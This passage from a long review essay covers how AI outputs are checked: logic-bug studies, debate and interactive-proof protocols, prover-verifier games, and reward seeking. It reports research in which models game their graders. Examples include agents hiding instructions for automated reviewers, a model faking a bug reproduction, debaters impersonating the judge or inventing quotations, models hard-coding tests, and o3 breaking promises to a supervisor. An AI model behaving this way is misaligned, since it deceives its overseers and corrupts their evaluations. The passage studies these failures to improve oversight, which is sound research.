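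The estimate depends heavily on the overlap, which is hard to measure. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared two tools that Google uses on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, the language-model system BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. Separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 found an overlap of about 60%. The estimate also assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, and it is unaffected by flaws that neither tool can detect.

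Confirming flaws can also become a bottleneck. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company's models had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them.

### Bugs that break an unwritten rule

Automated tools detect many bugs because the program crashes or touches memory it shouldn't. A logic bug produces no such signal. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) gives an example from a Rust library that searches text for patterns. The pattern was "any character followed by abb, or else b alone", and the text was "zabb". The whole text matches, but the library returned only the final "b". Only someone who knew the rules for matching could tell the answer was wrong.

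Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, which programmers call invariants. The study tested four ways of using a language model to find them:

- **Agentic code review:** the model reads the source code and looks for flaws.
- **Informal correctness proofs:** the model tries to prove in ordinary language that the code is correct, and any step that fails points to a possible bug.
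- **Assisted fuzzing:** the model helps a program that runs the software on large numbers of generated inputs.
- **Symbolic execution:** the model directs an engine that runs the code on symbols instead of specific values, to work out which inputs lead where.

The test set had 21 bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026, from four open-source projects. As Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, explains, the model received the code as it was before the repair and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run, with three runs per bug. A bug counted as found if any input made the repaired and unrepaired versions behave differently. In the blind trials, the model had to infer the broken rule from the code. In the informed trials, the researchers told it the rule. Claude Mythos 5 got these results:

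| Method | Found blind | Found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of which the engine confirmed |

The two simplest methods worked best, and knowing the rule made a very large difference, so much of the difficulty seems to be working out what the code is supposed to do. The comparison probably exaggerates this, because a rule the researchers chose for a known bug also hints at where to look.

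Newer models were much better at inferring the rules. Pogorelec reports that in blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The researchers also found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler and other software, which the models can't have remembered from training. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of them. Rust guarantees that code without the keyword `unsafe` never accesses invalid memory. When the researchers asked Claude to prove this, it produced dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program that reads freed memory. Because the rule was public and precise, running the program was enough to show the violation.

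The grading method relied on repairs that people had already made. A new logic bug has no repaired version to compare with, so someone has to decide whether the strange behaviour is a mistake. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent infer properties that code should have and then test them automatically. The agent found real bugs in the widely used Python packages NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, but the team reported them to the developers only after extensive manual checking.

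### Measurements the system can influence

Some checks would be reliable if the system under test couldn't affect them. Ding and colleagues surveyed AI agents that carry out research, some of which write a paper and submit it to an automated reviewer. The reviewer is a language model that takes the paper as input, so the paper's author can hide instructions in it, for example in white text on a white background. If a filter catches 99% of such attempts, an agent that makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it, and one fabricated result may be enough to mislead later research that builds on it.

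Training against a single reviewer can teach the agent such tricks even if the agent doesn't plan them, as with the learned judges described earlier.

Software tests can have the same weakness. *Finding Bugs using LLMs*, by engineers at the database company Materialize, describes a model that claimed to have reproduced a bug but had inserted an artificial failure that completely changed how the program ran. The remedy is to test an unmodified copy somewhere the model can't reach. Protecting a test this way is much harder when the measurement is a person's opinion, which the model can change through persuasion, or when the model may recognise the test and behave differently.

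### Ranking the checks

Ding and colleagues rank the checks available to research agents in eight tiers, based on whether passing a check means the claim is true and how hard it is for an agent to pass without being right.

| Tier | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound formal verifier | Theorem proving |
| 2 | Running code against tests | Programming agents |
| 3 | Physical experiment or simulator | Robotic laboratories |
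| 4 | Comparison with cited sources | Literature reviews |
| 5 | Learned verifier or other proxy reward | Automated research loops |
| 6 | Human expert's judgement | Research by people and AI together |
| 7 | Agreement between agents, or logs | Teams of agents |
| 8 | A model's own judgement | Language models as judges |

Most research by language-model agents relies on the lower tiers. Nine of the systems in the survey ran a closed loop, in which the system uses the results of one round to choose what to try next without human intervention. Of these, only CAMEO, a materials-science system from 2020 that predates language-model agents, had its loop validated by physical experiments.

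The ranking is useful for comparing types of check, but a particular check can be much better or worse than its tier suggests. The weak test suites described earlier accepted many wrong programs that a careful expert might have rejected. Placing learned verifiers above human experts is also odd, since developers often train these verifiers to imitate people.

Ding and colleagues also refer to a "reliability cliff", a sharp fall in agreement with the truth as soon as a mechanical check is no longer available. They cite a 2026 paper by Narasimhan and Narasimhan for this, but discuss it in only one sentence and give no figures.

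Other experiments suggest a gradual decline, at a rate that varies. Reddy M and Karmakar used a simple learned verifier, which judged programs by surface features, to pick the best of several candidates, and compared its choices with those of a verifier that ran the programs. The learned verifier's choices were 64% as good with 16 candidates, 40% as good with 128, and 13% as good with 2,048. In a larger set of possible programs, the figure fell to 32% with 4,096 candidates. On real programming problems, a stronger language-model judge held up significantly better than a weaker one. In the access-policy experiment described earlier, a model trained with a language-model judge scored between the two runs that used exact rewards.

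How much reliability a developer loses depends on the judge, the task and how hard the generator optimises. These measurements all come from tasks that have an exact check, because researchers needed one to measure the loss. Nobody can measure it the same way for policy advice, which has no exact check, and the loss there might be larger.

### Can people judge alignment research?

Alignment research is the most contested case, because some researchers hope to hand much of it over to AI systems. Some of its questions have answers that an experiment can measure, such as whether a critic model helps people find more bugs. But the claim that a certain training method will keep a model honest, even when the model is far more capable than people, has all four problems at once. Researchers disagree about what honesty requires, and they may not learn whether the claim is true until such a model exists.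 No number of honest answers would prove it, although a single lie would refute it. And a dishonest model could behave well whenever it suspected a test.

Pessimists such as Wentworth worry most about this kind of claim. A mistake in a proposed training method could stay hidden until the model was powerful enough for it to matter, and by then it might be too late to correct. An AI system could also produce a lot of plausible conceptual work that reviewers could not reliably tell from correct work.

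Leike thinks people can evaluate alignment research more easily than they can produce it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he explains how AI assistance might extend what people can judge. Level one contains tasks that people can evaluate reliably alone. Level two contains tasks they can evaluate with an assistant trained only on level one, such as finding the bugs in the large codebase described earlier. Level three needs an assistant from level two, and so on. Leike thinks level two alone might get us very far. It would give people all the alignment research that has no flaws they would recognise once pointed out.

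This check is one-sided, however, because if the assistant finds no flaw, the work may be sound or the assistant may have missed something. Leike also concedes that nobody knows how to tell reliably which level a task is on. A model might learn to recognise the tasks that its overseers can't evaluate and misbehave on those.

Leike proposes a way to test whether assistance helps. Researchers take a real answer and have a person or a model insert a subtle flaw. They then show evaluators the original or the altered version at random, with or without an assistant, and record how often the evaluators find the flaw. In an earlier trial on summaries, people found more flaws when they had model-written critiques, though Leike called the effect subtle. An audience member pointed out the main weakness, which is that an assistant might learn to spot signs of tampering instead of errors. *FindTheFlaws*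 (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) supplies annotated errors for research of this kind. Nobody appears to have run such a trial on alignment research itself.

Two of the disputes described earlier offer some indirect evidence about the experimental part, because they were about published experiments in or close to alignment. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that a well-known study of misleading language models had left text out of its reward models' input, and Zhu and Kang found right answers in an answer key that was supposed to be all wrong. In both cases outsiders found the problem by going through the materials and rerunning the experiment, which supports Leike's view that people can evaluate this sort of work. But other researchers had already cited the first study as evidence, so an error can do some damage before anyone finds it.

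Evaluators also need access to the materials behind a result. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. The survey also cites a 2026 study of people supervising a programming agent. When they could see only the program's output, they couldn't tell where the faults lay, so they never got a fully successful result. Letting them see the code solved this problem. A reviewer who receives only the finished paper from an AI researcher is in a similar position to the people who couldn't see the code.

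None of this shows that people can judge the conceptual part of alignment research. The logic-bug study is mildly encouraging, since the best model inferred enough about unwritten rules to find 15 of 21 bugs. But the researchers could check each find against a known repair, and there is no equivalent check for a new argument about future AI systems. For now, the case for delegating experiments that other people can rerun is much stronger than the case for delegating conceptual work.

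### How tasks become checkable

Several kinds of software bug have recently become easier to check for, usually because someone wrote down a rule. In *The wrong crash*, Bergmann (2026) found that two related vulnerabilities in the programming language PHP had the same flaw: something that outlived a web request still pointed into the request's memory. Bergmann turned this into a rule that a program could check. Two weeks after the release that fixed both vulnerabilities, a run meant to confirm a known bug crashed in an unexpected place, and the check identified the variable responsible. The crash revealed a new vulnerability with a severity rating of 9.2 out of 10.

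Another method is to create a reference answer. matklad recommends writing both a fast and a slow version of an algorithm and comparing their outputs on random inputs. The slow version is usually simpler and so easier to get right. A small fuzzer that matklad wrote for the text-matching library found the bug described above and one other, though matklad says this is weak evidence because the target was known in advance. Exposing information that a check needs can also help. The developers of TigerBeetle, a database, made its internal timestamps visible so that outside testers could detect errors more easily.

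Existing tests can also check whether bugs that a model proposes are real. Materialize's engineers found hundreds of valuable bugs with language models, and say many would have remained speculation without test frameworks to confirm them.

Formal proofs now take less work to produce, so some software that was once only tested has been proved to have certain properties. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports formal proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the specification and the assumptions becomes the bottleneck. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had a model formalise a software kit, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. The bugs were real, but the exercise couldn't show that the code was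 correct, because the model had also written the formal description of the code.

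## Can a hard judgement be reduced to steps that can be checked?

A verifier that can ask questions can check some claims it couldn't check by reading alone, even when whoever makes the claim is far more capable. Researchers hope to use this to replace one judgement that is too hard for people with a few that people can make.

### Questioning an untrusted prover

In an interactive proof, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. The prover may be far more powerful than the verifier, and it may lie. Completeness means that an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness is slightly weaker than for an exact checker, because *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) allows a small probability that the verifier accepts a false statement.

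In a textbook example, a colour-blind verifier holds two balls that look identical to it. The prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier puts them behind its back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. A prover who can see a difference always answers correctly. If the balls were the same colour, the prover could only guess, and would be right in all 20 of 20 rounds about once in a million attempts.

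Interaction greatly extends what a verifier can check. A "no" answer to a problem in NP may have no short certificate, but the theorem IP = PSPACE shows that it has an interactive proof. The same is true for every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time. The verifier's work stays polynomial, though the prover's may be enormous.

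### Finding the first disputed step

Two provers who disagree make the verifier's job much simpler. Suppose the task is to start with 7 and then, a million times, square the number, add 1 and keep the last six digits. The provers, Alice and Bob, report different final numbers, and the verifier has time to do only one of the million steps.

The verifier asks Alice and Bob for the number after step 500,000. If their answers match, the dispute begins in the second half; otherwise, it begins in the first. The verifier then asks about the middle of that half, and so on. Each question halves the disputed stretch, and 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, so 20 questions reduce it to a single step. Alice and Bob now agree on the number before that step and disagree on the number after it. The verifier does one squaring and one addition to find out who is wrong.

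This works only if both provers follow the same fixed procedure, because otherwise there is no agreed next step to examine. The verifier must also be able to judge a single step. At least one prover must be honest, because if both report the same wrong number, there is no dispute to examine.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how few bits the verifier has to read in a variant of debate called cross-examination. Alice writes out the value of every gate in a logic circuit, where each gate combines two bits into one. Bob points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. In a circuit with about a million gates, Alice has to write out about a million values, but the verifier reads only 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate Bob chose and three give that gate's value and its two inputs.

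### Debating a human judgement

The last step can be either arithmetic or a question for a person. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed supervising AI through debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model picks the winner. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that honesty is the best strategy.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One model writes a large set of code changes, and a second model, the critic, claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing through it. The critic disputes one step of the trace, a call to an outside library, and the first model cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the production system runs a different version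 of the library. A person can check which version it runs without reading the rest of the code.

The first experiment used images of handwritten digits that only the debaters could see. According to Guan and colleagues, one debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, four or six in all. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that these pixels helped the judge classify images more accurately.

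IP = PSPACE lets a verifier check any computation in PSPACE with only one prover, but the theorem doesn't apply to human judgement. Its proof translates the whole computation into algebra, and nobody has a formula for what a person will decide. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem fails when the computation can consult a black box, such as human judgement, but that a debate between two provers still works.

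The original theory of debate also assumed the honest debater could do an exponential amount of computation, which no real model can. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as the task grows. If a model drafted a contract, a person would read the same small number of sentences whether the contract was ten pages long or a thousand. The debaters would rely on their own predictions of what people would say about the other sentences.

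The drawback is that the debater has to write out the entire argument in enough detail that people could check all of it, given enough time. In the software example, the debater has to document how and why every piece of the code works.

### Arguments that nobody can refute

Recursive debate avoids this burden by letting the debaters split a claim into parts and pursue only the disputed part. But a dishonest debater can split an easy question into parts so hard that neither side can find the flaw. Beth Barnes described this in 2020, and it is now known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

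Let x be the product of two very large primes, and suppose Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. A quick test shows Bob that x isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of the ten claims is false. He would have to find a factor to know which one, and no known method can do that for numbers this large in a reasonable time, so he has to guess a range. Alice splits that range into ten more, and before long they are arguing about a range that contains no factors.

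In the million-step calculation, Bob could compute the right number at every midpoint, so he always knew which half to challenge. Here he knows only that a flaw exists, and neither he nor Alice knows where it is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this kind of argument arose naturally in Barnes's experiments, so some debates may tend to produce it.

Their reply, prover-estimator debate, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice splits the claim as before, and Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks one part and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. Her reward grows with the size of Bob's error in the direction she named.

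Suppose exactly one of ten parts is false and neither Alice nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true and adds that they aren't all true, which is enough to reject Alice's main claim. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If Alice splits that part in the same way, Bob's error shrinks to about 0.01, and Alice's reward shrinks too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this against any dishonest Alice, using more computation than Alice but not vastly more. This holds only if Alice splits each claim into few parts. For q parts, the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion when q is ten.

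An honest Alice needs a stable argument, meaning one where small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. But an argument with 100 essential steps could be certain to fail even if each step had only a 1% chance of being wrong. Bob can defeat such an argument even when it is correct, because nothing in the protocol distinguishes it from an obfuscated one.

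Splitting an argument into smaller stages doesn't fully solve this. A split's stability is measured by ρ, the largest factor by which the split can multiply a doubt about its parts. For the drug studies ρ is 4, and for a claim that two halves of a calculation are both right it is 2. With d levels of splitting, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), on a scale where the last round is worth up to 1. For a million-step calculation split into halves 20 times, the guaranteed reward is less than one part in two million, which would be a very faint training signal. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the theorem, its main result, wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.

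### Doing without a second debater

Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two models with equal abilities, at least one of which tells the truth. An overseer who doesn't trust any model has no good reason to assume this. They therefore return to a single prover and ask when it can work with human judgement treated as a black box.

It can't work for every computation. If a result depends on a huge number of human answers all being right, a verifier would have to check every one. They assume instead that the computation is robust, so that its result stays the same even if a small fraction of the answers change. One of their protocols then works as follows:

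1. The prover carries out the computation and lists every question for a person, along with the answer it expects.
2. It sends the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which stops it from changing the list later.
3. It proves that the claimed result follows from the list. This part no longer involves human judgement, so standard methods apply.
4. The verifier picks entries at random and puts those questions to a real person.

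Suppose the result can change only if more than 1% of the answers are wrong. If the result is false, a random sample of 200 answers has about an 87% chance of including a wrong one, and a sample of 500 has over a 99% chance. The sample size needed depends on the robustness of the computation, not on the number of answers. This guarantee assumes that the prover can't break the cryptography. Other protocols for robust computations hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but the verifier has to do more work.

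Robustness is a strong assumption for some of the tasks that motivate this research. Chen and colleagues borrow the example of a long legal contract from the paper on doubly-efficient debate. According to that paper, misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. One bad clause can make a contract with 1,000 clauses fail, so a single wrong answer in 1,000 can change the verdict. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. That protects against scattered human mistakes, but a dishonest prover can concentrate its lies on one clause. Even if 100 people judge every clause, about 50 false answers out of 100,000 are enough to change the majority on that clause. The method is much better suited to questions that depend on the overall weight of the evidence.

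A more basic limit, which Chen and colleagues also state, is that the verifier must have a description of the computation, even if carrying it out would take too long. Someone who doesn't know any procedure for a task, such as the conceptual alignment research discussed earlier, can't use the protocol to check it. Chen and colleagues leave that case as an open problem.

### Rewinding the model

In the single-prover protocol, the cryptographic fingerprint stops the prover from adapting its answers to the verifier's questions. Guan and colleagues get the same result by rewinding the model. The verifier saves a copy of the model's state, asks one question, restores the saved state and asks the next. The restored state holds no record of earlier questions, so the model can't coordinate its answers.

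The method needs no cryptography and works even against a prover with unlimited computing power. But it requires a robust computation that someone can describe, and it fails if a dishonest model has any storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. For example, an AI agent that can write to a file or a website between questions could leave itself notes there.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on digit images, using an ordinary program as the prover. Each computation ran a weak classifier on many sets of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote. The largest had about 67 million votes, and changing the result would typically have required changing about 31% of them. The verifier checked only about 80 votes and would have had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result.

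The test shows that the protocol runs, but the task didn't need it. As the paper acknowledges, a verifier could estimate a majority just as well by sampling about 80 votes without a prover. The protocol becomes necessary when later questions depend on earlier answers, and in these computations none did. The prover also took about 60 times as long as counting the votes.

### Writing for a weaker reader

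Prover-verifier games change how a model writes, whereas the methods so far change how a verifier questions it. In the version that Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues developed at OpenAI in 2024, a small verifier model learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A larger model then trains to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts and, in a "sneaky" role, wrong solutions that it also accepts. The verifier trains on the new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

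Reddy M and Karmakar cite the most useful result, that solutions written to convince the weaker model were also easier for people to check. But they warn that a model that must always write checkable arguments may leave out valid ideas that are hard to put in that form. Elasky and colleagues add that these games reward clear reasoning rather than true conclusions. The training also needs problems with known answers for the verifier to learn from.

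### Debates in front of real judges

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several earlier experiments in which judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate, at least when the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Human judges often went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. But in many of these experiments the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, so part of the benefit of debate came from having someone quote it. When judges can see everything the debaters can, the advantage of debate is smaller and less consistent.

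In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people without hiding any text from them. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, read an exchange and then chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words.

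| What the judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned a single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then took a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the gains in the first and last rows were statistically significant. They are encouraging, but individuals who had read a debate were still wrong about four times in ten, compared with five in ten for guessing. The debate group started lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differed by nine points, which could easily be chance with roughly 100 people per experiment.

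After reading debates, the AI judge GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. When panels made up of copies of one model held group discussions, a lone member with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone member with the wrong answer corrected it. The reverse was true in panels of different models.

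Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate may help an AI judge when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In their experiments, a stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. For three of five pairs of models, adding the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and both conditions held. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly repeated the critic's claims. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

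### Training a model through debate

Debate might stop helping a judge once the debaters have been trained to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model learned to play both Alice, who solved a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticised the solution. A weaker model, kept fixed during training, judged eight times whether Alice's final answer was right. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25.

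Learned judges have a common problem: they can be fooled into passing wrong answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed near 20%. The same problem appeared in the DeepMind experiment when there was no critic. Alice learned to add comments impersonating the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions did this. When Bob, the critic, was present, these tricks didn't become common, and the judge stayed about as accurate as before.

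Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with it and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the rewards, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last. With debate, accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas without debate it declined. That stability may be the more useful result, because on a task with no answer key, a developer wouldn't know when to stop training.

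Debate didn't make the critic, Bob, honest. The researchers had told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but the reward favoured objecting, so Bob learned to find fault with almost everything. In early trials, Bob won nearly every debate by writing very long critiques. Limiting critiques to 150 words or less prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training without such limits. When they weakened the judge further, Bob began to invent quotations from Alice's solutions. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the damage.

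Bob was also trained separately, using the answer key. It learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately when that was its only task, but it improved slowly when it had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. This may be because the judge's verdicts were hard to change or too noisy to learn from.

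## Does training on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks?

Exact checkers exist mostly for mathematics, programming and formal proof, but people also want help with medicine, law and policy. Many developers hope that training a model on tasks where a computer can check its answers will make it more capable and more careful everywhere else. Practice at mathematics might improve a model's skill at analysing a contract, and being rewarded only for right answers might lead it to aim for them even when nobody can check. A model that gained the skill without the aim could become better at misleading the people who rely on it.

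### Skill outside mathematics and code

Some skills probably carry over. Splitting a problem into cases, testing a claim on an example and going back after a contradiction help with reading a contract as well as with proving a theorem. But practice at mathematics doesn't teach a model which drugs interact or what a court has ruled.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that as training with verifiable rewards has advanced, models have also improved consistently at writing, dialogue and general problem solving. This is weak evidence that training on checkable tasks caused the improvement, because companies change many other things between one model and the next.

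A cleaner test would train one copy of a model on mathematics, leave another copy alone and compare their medical or legal answers. Someone would still have to grade those answers, and the result could depend heavily on the grading method. In the rubric experiment described earlier, a panel of models mostly chose the trained model's medical answers when the panel used the rubric, and the original model's when it didn't. An apparent gain in a field without an exact checker may therefore come partly from the model producing answers that better fit the graders' criteria.

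Yang and colleagues survey many methods for rewarding open-ended work directly, which suggests researchers don't expect transfer from mathematics and code to be enough.

### Solving problems and judging solutions

If learning to solve problems also taught a model to spot mistakes, developers could use the model as a judge where they have no exact checker. Chen and colleagues tested this within mathematics, so the skill didn't have to carry over to a different subject. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes in two ways. Generation training rewarded the model for solving problems. Self-verification training rewarded it for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. Half of the solutions it judged were right, so it couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict.

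They then had each model judge solutions written by a different model:

| Model size | Accuracy as a judge before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Learning to solve problems barely changed the smallest model's judgement and made the middle one's worse. It improved the largest model's judgement nearly as much as training it to judge did, so the gap between the two kinds of training might be smaller in models larger than those tested.

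Transfer in the other direction, from judging to solving, worked better. Models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them. Across six sets of problems, the smallest model averaged 21.7% after training to judge and 20.2% after training to solve, and the largest averaged 38.4% and 38.9%. The largest model also used about a quarter as many tokens after training to judge. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model getting better at noticing when a solution is going wrong. To test this, they used GPT-4.1 to insert mistakes into partly finished solutions. The model trained to judge recovered from them more often than the one trained to solve. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best average for the smallest and largest models.

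Reasoning that looks careful is poor evidence that a model was careful. Chen and colleagues cite analyses of models that appeared to recheck their work, but the recheck usually had little effect on the final answer. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't discourage this.

All of these experiments were in mathematics, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether the results hold in other domains. Self-verification training also still needed an automatic check against reference answers to label the solutions. Even in mathematics, the results for the two smaller models show that a developer can't assume a model that solves problems well also judges solutions well.

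### The right reward and the wrong goal

Aims are harder to study than skills because two models can give the same answers for different reasons. In one well-known experiment, an agent in a video game earned a reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. The reward was accurate, since the game detected exactly when the agent reached the coin. But running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward during training, so the reward did not favor either, and the difference matters only when the coin is somewhere else.

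One possible unintended goal for a language model is the reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, a test or a monitor.

Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward seeking from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. Suppose a model could pass some unit tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. If it does so because it works out that this would earn a higher reward, it is both reward-seeking and reward hacking. If it holds back only because it expects the grader to notice, it is reward-seeking but behaves as intended. A simple game-playing agent can hack its reward without any concept of a reward.

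### When cheating spreads

Learning to cheat on checkable tasks can affect behaviour elsewhere. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models that had learned to hack rewards in coding environments went on to misbehave more broadly. Højmark and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

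MacDiarmid and colleagues studied one remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt states that the hack is acceptable. The model may still exploit the tests, but doing so no longer violates its instructions. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial remedy and cite later work in which models trained this way still generalised badly.

An exact checker can prevent the problem earlier. If its specification covers everything the developer wants, no wrong answer earns a reward, and the model gets no practice at cheating. Exact checkers may therefore improve behaviour even on tasks they can't check. This benefit could be large. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AI systems routinely hard-code test cases, train on the test set or play down problems to score well. However, IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models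 to misbehave* describes research on how other flaws in a training environment can lead to misbehaviour even when the reward function is correct.

### Siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues measured reward seeking by training two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, that gave the copies opposite beliefs about their grader. One set of documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and another authority that prefers ordinary for-loops. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote code. If 80% of the first copy's programs used comprehensions and 30% of the second's did, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points. A capable model might have recognised the test if the researchers had stated the preferences in the prompt instead.

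They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions tended to side with the grader more, whether the other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. The later versions had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to authorities in general.

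Another experiment set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but it needed that tool to complete the task. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
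| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early one. A developer who tested only that condition would have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

The 87% is close to how often the late version broke the promise before it trained on any of the documents, so the main effect was to make it honest when honesty seemed advantageous. Højmark and colleagues also suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more prominent in general, which would lower all four figures. The trend was stronger in some coding evaluations than in others.

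They checked the method on models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap in the grader's favour was 86 points with that training and 33 points without it. A second model, which had not learned to hack as thoroughly, changed much less. These results support the measurement and suggest that practice at hacking can make a model more reward-seeking in general.

The o3 result may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, failed to replicate it in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after training with verifiable rewards. o3 and Olmo 3 differ in too many ways to tell why the results differed, and one failed replication doesn't overturn the original finding. But it is evidence against Meinke's claim that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, at least for models from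 outside the leading companies.

### Why varied training might favour reward seeking

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how behaviours spread in group-relative training. In each batch of training, a behaviour gains strength by

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage (the group-relative push described earlier), and κη is a constant that depends on the training setup. The report found that combining a behaviour's starting frequency with its advantage under the reward predicted its spread better than the starting frequency alone.

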